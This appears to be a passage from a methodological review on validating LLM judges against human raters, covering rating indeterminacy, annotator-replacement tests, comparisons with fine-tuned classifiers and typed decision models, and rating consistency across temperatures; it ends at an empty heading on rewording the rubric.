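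Suppose six of ten raters say "yes", a reply that encourages saving uses guilt, and four say "no". The four may have skimmed the reply or clicked the wrong button, in which case "yes" is the right label and a larger panel will make that clearer. They may also understand guilt differently from the other six. Someone who considers family obligation a good reason to save would give the same answer next week, and the majority label then only records which view was more common among the people hired. Or all ten may see both readings, because the rubric doesn't say whether future gratitude counts as guilt. Their answers then reflect how people choose when they are torn, and the majority might be "no" if the same ten rated the reply again.

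Adding raters helps only with disagreement caused by carelessness. Asking the same raters again helps identify stable differences of opinion, but it doesn't distinguish a careless rater from one who is torn between answers, since both may change their answer.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. They show that such cases can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

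### Forced choices and response sets

Most rating tasks are forced-choice, meaning the rater must pick exactly one answer. The alternative is to let the rater mark every answer that seems reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked answers a response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both.

In their model, each person has a stable response set, made up of the answers they would endorse after reading carefully. Inattention can turn this into a different set. If the set contains both answers and the task allows only one, the person has to choose. Leaving inattention aside,

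share who answer "yes" = share who accept only "yes" + *t* × share who accept both

where *t* is the fraction of torn people who settle on "yes". The 60% in the pension example could mean that six people accept only "yes" and four accept only "no". It could also mean that all ten accept both and six happened to pick "yes". Many other combinations fit equally well, so forced choices alone can't reveal what people considered reasonable, however many ratings a team collects.

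Researchers then have to combine the ratings. Suppose that three of the ten accept only "yes", three accept only "no", and four accept both, of whom three pick "yes" when forced. There are three common ways to summarise this:

- The gold label keeps the most popular forced choice, which is "yes".
- The distribution of forced choices keeps the split, 60% "yes" and 40% "no".
- The response-set shares record how many people find each answer reasonable, which is 70% for "yes" and 70% for "no". They can add up to more than 100% because a torn person counts towards both.

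A judge that answers "no" is wrong by the gold label, although as many people find "no" reasonable as "yes". To use the response-set shares instead, researchers ask the judge several times per item which answers are reasonable, and measure how far its shares are from the human ones.

The choice of comparison can change which judge looks better. Suppose people and two judges rate 100 chatbot replies as manipulative or not. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the people agree on which answers are reasonable, and that they choose "not manipulative" when both are. The answer in brackets is the forced choice.

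| Replies | Number | People | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly manipulative | 20 | yes (yes) | yes (yes) | yes (yes) |
| Subtly manipulative | 10 | yes (yes) | yes (yes) | no (no) |
| Ambiguous | 20 | both (no) | both (yes) | no (no) |
| Harmless | 50 | no (no) | no (no) | no (no) |

On forced choices, judge B matches people on 90 of the 100 replies and judge A on 80. On response sets, A matches on all 100 and B on 70. B misses a third of the clearly manipulative replies and identifies none of the ambiguous ones, while A differs from people only in which answer it picks for ambiguous replies when forced to choose. A reasonable reader could consider 50 of the replies manipulative, which is the count A's response sets give, while B's give 20.

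B is still the better choice for a team that wants to know what people would say when forced to choose. People would call 30 replies manipulative, while B calls 20 and A calls 50. The team has to decide which of the two questions it is asking before it can say which judge is better. It could also add a line to the rubric telling raters to answer "no" when in doubt. If A followed that instruction, it would match people on every reply by either measure.

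Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 real rating tasks with 9 commercial models. They checked how well each judge reproduced human decisions about which outputs to block, and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. When the task was to rate the fluency of news summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Both models are long out of date, but the problem comes from how judges are compared with human raters, so it could affect newer models too.

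The size of the problem depends on how often a rater who gives the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the invented example, this is true of people's ratings on 20 of the 70 replies they clear, or 29%. The models in the study differed widely, with estimated rates from 10% to 53% on fluency alone. Selecting judges by simple measures such as percentage agreement and kappa gave inferior judges even when the human rate was low. The best measure based on the full distribution of forced choices did nearly as well as response sets until the human rate reached about 20–30%.

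Guerdan and colleagues had no response sets from people, so they calculated what these would be from existing forced choices, at different levels of ambiguity within the range they had seen in the models. Their experiments therefore show that rankings can flip by a lot, but not how often they would flip with real raters.

They first recommend telling raters what to do with ambiguous items, for example adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. In their experiments, collecting ratings in both formats for just 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. A team that rewrites its rubric still has to check the new version against human ratings. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other, but not with human raters.

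### The Alternative Annotator Test

Gold labels are also an unfair comparison when the question is whether the judge rates as well as a person, because a pooled rating is easier to match than one individual's, as the empathy study showed. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy, four people labelled 48 chatbot responses, of which 38 were complete. On the complete ones, pairs of people agreed with a kappa of 0.63. The judge reached 0.70 against the majority label and 0.93 against the label on which all four people agreed. The 0.93 excludes every response that people found hard to classify, so it is weak evidence of how the judge would do on a whole study.

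A fairer comparison holds out each person in turn and asks how well that person matches the others, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does to get a human baseline. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It works as follows:

1. Have at least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 items.
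2. Set one person aside. On each item, calculate how well that person's rating matches those of the remaining people, and how well the judge's rating matches them. With categories, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. Call the two shares *J* and *H*.
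4. Test whether *J* > *H* − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each person. Because every extra test is another chance of a lucky result, apply a correction that limits the expected share of false positives.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people against whom the judge succeeded. The judge passes if this is at least one half.

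Suppose the held-out person called a reply manipulative, but the other two people and the judge did not. The judge wins that item because it matches both of the other people, while the held-out person matches neither. Averaging *J* over all the people gives what Calderon and colleagues call the average advantage probability, the chance that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. This average is useful for comparing judges.

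The allowance can be generous. When the human raters are experts, a judge that does at least as well as the held-out person on 75% of items would still pass, given enough items, even if the person does at least as well as the judge on 90%.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with 3 to 13 raters each, using six models and four ways of prompting them. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open ones. Adding labelled examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help as much.

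The nine-out-of-ten result is weaker than it sounds because six models and four prompting methods allowed up to 24 attempts per dataset, and only one had to succeed. The correction in step 5 accounts for the number of people but not the number of judges tried. A team that tests many prompts and keeps the one that passes should therefore retest it on new items.

### Too few items with several ratings

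The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to rate every item. This is often unrealistic, since crowdworkers may rate a few items and leave. In some studies, few items have more than one rater. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems redraw scientific figures. In its pairwise comparisons, human raters expressed 2,990 clear preferences, and an LLM judge made the same choice in 72.4% of them. But only 154 pairs had more than one human rater, and on those pairs the raters agreed with each other 59.1% of the time.

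These results do not establish that the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. With only 154 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for human agreement runs from about 51% to 67%. The two percentages also come from different sets of items. If the 154 pairs were unusually difficult, people would look inconsistent and the judge would look good by comparison, even if both were equally accurate on every pair.

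Raters also need to rate some of the same items, so that a strict rater can be told apart from a bad batch of replies. For *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), three analysts each rated about 150 items, 100 of which were the same for everyone. Ratings of the shared items showed that one analyst was systematically stricter than the others. If each analyst had rated separate items, the strict analyst's items would have looked worse than the rest. In an experiment, a strict rater who happened to get more transcripts from one condition could create a false difference between conditions.

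Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version that doesn't need the same people throughout. Of their 20 datasets, 11 didn't meet the requirements of the earlier tests. The new procedure draws three human ratings for each item, regardless of who gave them, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three ratings on each item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times on random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if at least 95% of the repetitions satisfy

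alpha with the judge > alpha without the judge − 0.1 × (1 − alpha without the judge)

If people alone reach an alpha of 0.60, for example, their disagreement is 0.40, and alpha may drop by a tenth of that, to 0.56.

In simulations with known true labels, the test passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. The results were nearly the same whether each simulated person rated one item or all of them. But every item needs at least three human ratings, so the test wouldn't work on a dataset like that of *ReFigBench*. A team that wants to run this test and can afford 300 human ratings should collect three for each of 100 items instead of one for each of 300.

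Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best prompting method for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method.

No judge passed the test on the datasets about persuasion, loneliness and hate speech, which are close to the topics of human-AI interaction studies. On persuasion, the human raters alone had an alpha of 0.31. Replacing one of the three ratings with random labels in the same proportions would reduce alpha to about 0.10, and replacing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating reduced it to 0.06. Gemini's ratings were therefore no better than random ones at reproducing what the human raters agreed on in that dataset.

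### What a pass allows researchers to conclude

A judge that passes is roughly as good as one more rater from the same pool, for the same rubric and kind of items. That can justify using it in place of another such rater. There is some evidence that passing also tracks accuracy when a right answer exists. One dataset that Omar and colleagues used contains pictures of objects with known labels. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, naming the object in a picture is much less ambiguous than recognising manipulation.

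The Alternative Annotator Test is particularly weak for rare behaviours. Suppose that 5% of replies are manipulative, and that each of three people independently catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A judge that answers "no" to everything would tie with the held-out person on about 93% of replies, beat that person on 4.4%, mostly where the person raised a false alarm, and lose on 2.6%. With 100 replies and the allowance for crowdworkers, it would almost certainly pass the test without detecting any manipulation.

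Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, which studies of rare behaviours should use. The same useless judge would fail Omar and colleagues' test, because alpha corrects for chance agreement. Alpha would drop from 0.34 to 0.15, below the margin's limit of 0.27. The judge's sensitivity is still worth reporting separately.

Real judges can fail in this way too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can replace people in checking the sentence pairs of a grammar benchmark. On one benchmark, models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people (93.4%). But 5.5% of the pairs should have been flagged, and the models flagged only 9% to 20% of those, compared with 47% for a single person.

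The result also depends on which raters the researchers hired. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares judges with experts and crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. Across a series of judges, agreement with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. Either result could be reported simply as "agreement with humans". In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that when a pool contains a large group and a small group with different views, a judge that follows the large group tends to pass the test. They suggest running the test separately within each group when the minority view matters.

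Passing the test means very little when human raters barely agree. In the simulations, even random labels started to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement in real studies can fall below that level. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators labelled 90 items with a kappa of only 0.17. The judge agreed with the more expert annotator slightly better than the other annotator did, but that is a low bar. Different models agreed with each other at about 0.6, so a team that checked its judge only against other models would have thought the labels fairly reliable.

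Human raters may agree closely because they share a shortcut, such as judging outputs by their length. Tests that compare a judge with a human panel assess whether the judge can serve as another rater, so researchers need other evidence that the panel's ratings measure the intended construct.

### Should human judgement be the standard at all?

Chehbouni and colleagues object to how researchers treat LLM judges as stand-ins for human judgement. Early papers justified the judges by showing that their scores correlated with human ratings in existing benchmarks, but Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that many of those ratings were valid. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-generated text, which found inconsistent or missing definitions and vague instructions. Raters therefore often understood a criterion differently from the researchers who wrote it.

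They add that model judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Models' labels also tend to be more uniform than people's. This uniformity looks like high reliability, but on contested subjects such as hate speech it can hide disagreement that a study should report.

A defender of LLM judges can accept the criticism of human ratings and argue that there is little reason to keep paying for ratings this poor. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports the premise that human ratings are poor. Three people relabeled texts from published social science studies, and their reliability varied widely, sometimes falling below the usual thresholds for content analysis. Some of the low values reflect rare labels, since in four studies raw agreement exceeded 85% while alpha stayed below 0.45. Human raters may not be getting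 better, either. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves cite evidence that data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, has declined.

Human ratings don't deserve automatic trust, but human errors differ from those of an LLM judge. If a hundred crowdworkers each misread the rubric in their own way, many of their mistakes cancel out, whereas one judge's misreading causes a systematic error across the whole dataset. Researchers can also recruit raters who resemble the people a study is about, which matters when those people's reactions are part of what the study measures.

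How much weight to give human ratings depends on the construct. If a study measures whether a reply made users feel heard, the users' own ratings are the closest thing to a direct measurement, and a judge can only predict them. But whether a reply contains a leading question depends mostly on the text, and human raters can miss one just as a judge can. When the raters and the judge disagree about this, researchers should reread the passage before they count the judge as wrong.

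## Comparisons with trained classifiers

A classifier trained on thousands of examples labelled for exactly the quality a study measures usually matches or beats a prompted LLM judge. Studies with human participants seldom have that many labels, and without them a judge is usually the better choice. Many of the judge's losses to classifiers occur where the labellers followed rules that the written definition of the quality doesn't mention.

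### Building a trained classifier

Most classifiers in recent comparisons start from an encoder, a fairly small language model that converts a text into numbers instead of writing a reply. The best known is Google's BERT, from 2018, and RoBERTa and DistilBERT are variants of it. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) follows the usual procedure, in which the researcher splits a set of labelled texts into three parts. The first part is for fine-tuning, where a small layer added on top of the encoder gives each label a probability, and the training program adjusts the whole model to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher uses the second part to decide when to stop training, because a model that trains for too long memorises its examples. The third part, the held-out test set, is used only to calculate the reported score. This is usually macro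 F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

An encoder is much cheaper to run than an LLM. At January 2026 prices, Valdes Gonzalez estimates that labelling a million film reviews costs $12 to $33 with an encoder and $843 to $2,120 with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a typical experiment, though, the saving is small. At the lower of the two Claude prices, the almost 100,000 decisions in the DeepMind policy experiment would cost about $110, compared with $3 for RoBERTa. The difference would pay a human rater for a few hours, which is far too little time to label thousands of training examples for eight cues. For very large collections, however, the cost of an LLM is substantial. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, put the cost of labelling several million texts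 with a leading LLM at five to six figures.

A trained classifier's labels are easier to reproduce than an LLM judge's. Researchers can save the classifier's weights and get the same labels years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers online. Judges that run on downloadable models avoid this problem. Unlike a classifier, a judge needs no retraining when researchers change a definition partway through a study. OpenAI's "classifiers" for emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations are prompted LLMs, so a tool's name doesn't always indicate which method it uses.

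### Plain labels and researchers' own definitions

Two early papers compared prompted language models with different alternatives, so their findings can both be right. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT labelled texts better than crowdworkers. Bucher and Martini (2024) found that small fine-tuned classifiers beat GPT-4 and Claude on every classification task they tried.

Newer comparisons suggest that prompted models do better against trained classifiers when the labels are self-explanatory. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, tested prompted models up to GPT-5 on English and South Slavic texts. Most of these models matched or beat an encoder trained on 13,000 examples at classifying sentiment in parliamentary speeches, but trained encoders beat most of them at classifying the genre of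 web pages and the topic of news and speeches. "Positive" and "negative" need little explanation, but assigning a speech to one of 22 policy topics depends on the rules of a codebook. Valdes Gonzalez found a similar pattern with much larger training sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the best encoder on film reviews (96.5 against 94.8) but lost on news topics (91.4 against 94.6).

*Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in a survey into 22 categories. With one example per category in the prompt, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.71 against expert codes. After fine-tuning on 4,048 of the answers, it reached 0.87 on the remaining 1,024. Much of the gain came from the catch-all categories, where the experts' coding rules were unusual. They had filed answers such as "???" under "no reason", but the prompted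 model gave no usable label to more than 60% of the answers in that category. Putting definitions of all the categories in the prompt hardly changed its overall score. A support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier, had also done better than the prompt with examples on the same data, with a median F1 of 0.83 against 0.72. The advantage therefore came from training on the experts' labels, not from using a small model.

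*Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (Adam, Maier and Kogler, 2026) tested both methods with definitions that researchers had written themselves, for sentences that frame climate change as a threat or in terms of solutions. A German version of BERT, trained on 4,139 sentences for threats and 6,587 for solutions, reached an F1 of 0.83 on both. Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.78 with detailed rules and eight examples. The comparison may overstate BERT's advantage, because sentences from the same article could appear in both the training and test sets. A chatbot study would have the same problem if it divided one participant's messages between the two sets. Llama 4 Maverick is also weak by current standards, and it scored far below the leading models on most of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks.

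*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) reports the broadest test. It replaced the methods used in 24 language processing papers with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers without training for the task. Jev did at least as well as the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's own labels. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to labeling conventions that aren't stated in the label's name. In one hate speech dataset, for example, annotators also used "incitement to violence" for posts promoting hate groups. The label applied to 150 test posts, but Jev gave it to only 85.

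If that diagnosis is right, stating the conventions in the question should raise the score. Doing so raised it by only 2.5 points, while a full set of questions optimised on labelled examples raised it by 14.4. Either many conventions are hard to put into words, or they explain less of the gap than the diagnosis implies.

A trained classifier's advantage over an LLM judge is only valuable if the labels are accurate. The crowdworkers in the empathy study by Kumar and colleagues rated dismissive replies too generously, and a classifier trained on their ratings would learn to do the same. It could then beat an LLM judge on held-out crowd labels while being worse at recognising empathy.

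### How many labels it takes

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared prompted models with encoders on ten datasets of social media posts, each labelled as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The three best systems without training, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged 0.71, and an encoder fine-tuned on each dataset averaged 0.72.

Results on individual datasets varied much more. The three systems beat the encoders by 13 to 16 points on German Reddit posts, where the encoders had only 1,388 training texts, and lost by 17 to 22 points on GoEmotions, where the encoders had 24,802. Training set size may not explain this difference by itself, because prompting had no clear advantage on two other datasets with about 1,400 training texts. GoEmotions also has an unusual "joy" label, which combines many finer positive emotions. Jev labeled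 306 of the 2,034 "joy" texts as angry. The encoder had seen enough examples to learn the convention, so its lead on GoEmotions could come from the larger training set, the unusual label, or both.

Trained classifiers seem to do better than prompted models at finer distinctions. On a task with six emotions, Ibrahim and Zaki's best prompted model, Claude Opus 5, scored 61.9 out of 100, while a RoBERTa classifier from 2023 scored 71.6.

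A classifier that someone else trained is a much weaker option. When Piccolo and colleagues used encoders fine-tuned on one emotion dataset to label another, scores fell by 10 to 16 points, to well below those of the prompted models. An empathy classifier from another project may therefore do worse than a language model given a good rubric.

Teams with a few hundred labels have better options than fine-tuning an encoder. Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels to try to close the gap between untrained Jev and each paper's own method. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59% of the gap. Automatically rewriting Jev's questions and combining the answers closed 72%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open LLM, by training only a small set of added weights closed 97%.

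Finding enough examples to train a classifier takes more labeling when a quality is rare. If 5% of replies are manipulative, 500 randomly chosen replies will contain only about 25 positive examples. A judge can start rating without positive examples, but researchers still need them to estimate its sensitivity. Prompted models also have trouble with rare categories, and in the survey study the models' scores tended to fall as categories became less common.

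### From short texts to whole conversations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sentences, posts and short answers. Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison is the closest to what chatbot studies need, because 6 of its 18 tasks concern conversations between people. In 2026, they ran 19 LLMs on the same test items as a 2023 study, without examples in the prompt. These selected results are macro F1 scores out of 100.

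| Task | Random labels | RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | Best prompted LLM (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy in peer support | 33.3 | 71.6 | 6.4 | 31.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 59.7 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Persuasion, single utterances | 14.3 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 72.4 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
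| Persuasion, conversations | 50.0 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 75.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Stance | 33.3 | 36.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The last column slightly favours prompting, because it reports the best of 19 models, chosen after the results were known. Some of RoBERTa's defeats are also less informative than they look. On persuasion in conversations it scored 33.3, exactly what a program that always gave the same answer would score with two equally common labels. The training run seems to have failed, so this score is poor evidence of how well a classifier can do.

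The most striking result is for empathy, where even the best LLM did slightly worse than random labels. Kumar and colleagues found that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed well with experts on many components of empathy, and it is unlikely that every leading model has since lost this ability. More likely, the labels follow conventions that RoBERTa learned from examples but that the prompt didn't explain. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini was given examples with expert scores. A team reusing an existing label scheme for empathy should therefore test its judge on that scheme, even if the model has done well on another.

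Long conversations are difficult for trained classifiers. BERT and RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens at a time, fewer than 400 English words, while the average transcript in *The AI's Poker Face* had 1,350 words. Newer encoders accept longer texts, but a study that rates whole conversations also has few training examples. It gets only one per participant, so 452 participants provide at most 452 labels, whereas a study that rates single messages can collect thousands.

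More context can also cause a judge to make errors. In the climate study, BERT's F1 dropped to the low 0.70s without the preceding sentence. But Llama 4 Maverick, which was given the whole article, sometimes labelled a neutral sentence as solution-oriented because solutions appeared nearby. A judge given a full chat could similarly credit one message for the empathy in another.

### Typed decision models

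In September and October 2026, several companies released typed decision models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) defines these as models that take a text and questions with fixed options, and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. The best-known example is Jev, from the company TypeSafe. Most of these models are LLMs fine-tuned to return probabilities. Like LLM judges, they need no labels for the particular task, but they can only return answers from the list, as trained classifiers do.

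The accuracy of decision services seems to depend mainly on the underlying model. Piccolo and colleagues found that OpenAI's decision service labelled emotions as accurately as GPT-6 Luna, the LLM it runs on, and took a fifth of the time. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev trailed the best LLM on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points, at a median of one forty-fourth of the cost.

The probabilities are useful if they are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Across Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, Jev's answers with at least 90% confidence had a median accuracy of 81.5%. On empathy, they were right 38.3% of the time, barely more than the 37.1% expected from the mix of labels.

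Lukassen and colleagues put eight typed decision models and seven LLM judges through nine bias checks that other researchers had designed for LLM judges, plus three tests of their own. The model sees two answers, one known to be better, and picks one. Most of the checks then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or the tone of one of them. To separate bias from chance, the researchers calculated

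excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

They called a model biased on a test if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 5 percentage points.

Every typed decision model was biased on at least three of the twelve tests, and one was biased on eight. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, with an excess of 8 points for Jev and up to 24 for the others. None of the five LLM judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met the threshold for this bias. A claim that most people preferred one answer also biased five typed decision models but none of these judges. The typed decision models did better in one respect, since only three of them penalised padding in the better answer, while all five judges did.

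Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges had this weakness too. Some of the drop may be justified, because the two answers differed only in clarity and coherence, and an emotional rewrite can damage both. The result is still a concern for studies that compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one, because the tone itself could shift the ratings in one condition.

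Six of the eight typed decision models repeated over 99.7% of their verdicts on one of the two datasets, and the 2026 judges cost 37 times as much at the median. Researchers can remove the order effect by presenting the two answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Low confidence gives some warning that a cue may have flipped a verdict, because most cues mainly flipped close calls, though tone flipped confident verdicts as well. All the tests compared two answers, so they don't show how these models behave when they rate one reply at a time, as most studies with participants require.

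### Training a classifier on a judge's labels

Researchers can also combine the methods by having a judge label several thousand items, having people check a sample, and training a small classifier on the judge's labels to process the full collection. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues call this a teacher-student approach, and two of them had earlier used it to train a news-topic classifier without manual labels. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) cites Pangakis and Wolken as evidence that LLM labels can train classifiers effectively. The approach is worthwhile for millions of messages, or when sensitive transcripts can't leave a university's computers except for a small set that people have cleared for the judge. For 12,000 replies, it is simpler to have the judge label everything.

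*Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a collection of texts about car features, recommends first giving the LLM a sample of the human task. The LLM should label on its own only once it agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. The classifier is then trained on the LLM's labels and tested on human labels that were not used in training.

The human test set matters because the classifier learns the judge's systematic errors. Suppose a judge misses 30% of appeals to guilt because it mistakes the polite ones for kindness. A classifier that finds 90% of what the judge flags, and nothing else, will find 63% of the real cases (0.9 × 0.7). Its sensitivity would appear to be 90% if it were tested on more of the judge's labels.

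*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes label quality as a hard ceiling for any trained model. That describes the effect of systematic errors well but is too strict for random ones. If a judge's mistakes follow no pattern, a classifier trained on its labels can't learn them, and with enough examples it may become more accurate than the judge.

The people who check the labels can also repeat the judge's errors. *DALL* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Checkers should therefore rate each item before they see the judge's label. Their sample also has to include items the judge didn't flag, or they can't find what it missed.

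The classifier adds its own errors when the new texts differ from its training examples, as the encoders did when Piccolo and colleagues applied them to another dataset. In an experiment, these errors could differ between conditions if most of the training examples came from one condition.

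## Whether a judge gives the same rating again

An LLM judge may give the same text different ratings even when the prompt is identical, whereas a saved classifier always gives it the same label. The judge's ratings can also change when researchers reword the rubric, choose another scale or switch to a newer model. These changes often affect ratings more than chance variation between runs does, and rerunning the judge with the same wording, scale and model can't reveal their effects.

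### Running the same prompt again

How often a judge gives the same rating again depends on the task and the settings. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated model answers three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and gave 94% of them the same score each time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less consistency on open-ended questions from MT-Bench. Its most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. When rating summaries, Qwen 3 was consistent on coherence but not on fluency.

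Random variation mostly affects individual ratings. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated 30 responses for sycophancy five times at each of three temperatures. The average spread between runs rose with temperature, from 0.07 to 1.01 points. But the mean of the five ratings tracked the intended level of sycophancy equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. Experiments also average over hundreds of replies, which reduces random errors further. These errors still matter when the differences being measured are small. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in its average scores was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

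A judge can also repeat the same mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small GPT-2 model answer 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 responses from 0 to 100. Two small judges that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored every response three times with the same rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
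| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with humans | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. Human disagreement can't explain the judges' low correlations with people, because ratings from pairs of people correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for this kind of rating. Tiwari uses "reliability" to mean agreement with people. In standard measurement terms, both judges were reliable but not valid. Both are also far weaker than current models, so their correlations with people are a poor guide to what a study would get today.

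### What a temperature of zero does

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each possible token. At a temperature of 1, it picks at random according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token, and at 0 the model always picks it. For a judge that answers "yes" or "no", where *p* is the probability of "yes" at a temperature of 1,

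odds of "yes" at temperature *T* = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*T*)

Suppose *p* is 55% for a borderline reply. The judge outputs "yes" in 55% of runs at temperature 1, in 88% at 0.1, and in all of them at 0. The reply is just as borderline at the lower temperatures, but the repeated runs no longer show it.

The answer still depends on arbitrary choices. If a slight rewording lowers *p* from 55% to 45%, every run at temperature 0 changes from "yes" to "no". With 100 such replies, the count of manipulative replies would fall from 100 to 0. At temperature 1, it would fall only from about 55 to about 45.

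Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". They had three small open models pick the best of five answers, with 100 runs per question at each of five temperatures. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, which is 1 when all runs agree. Omega was necessarily 1 at temperature 0, but between 0.42 and 0.80 at the other temperatures.

Commercial models don't always give the same answer at temperature 0. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) found in *Navigating the Prompt Space* that answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could vary at this setting. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, and its probability of choosing the first option ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They report that this range persisted at temperature 0 and attribute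 it to hardware and rounding.

Temperature 0 is still a sensible setting for the final ratings, since it makes them easier to reproduce. Rating a subsample several times at temperature 1 will show which items are borderline.

### Rewording the rubric

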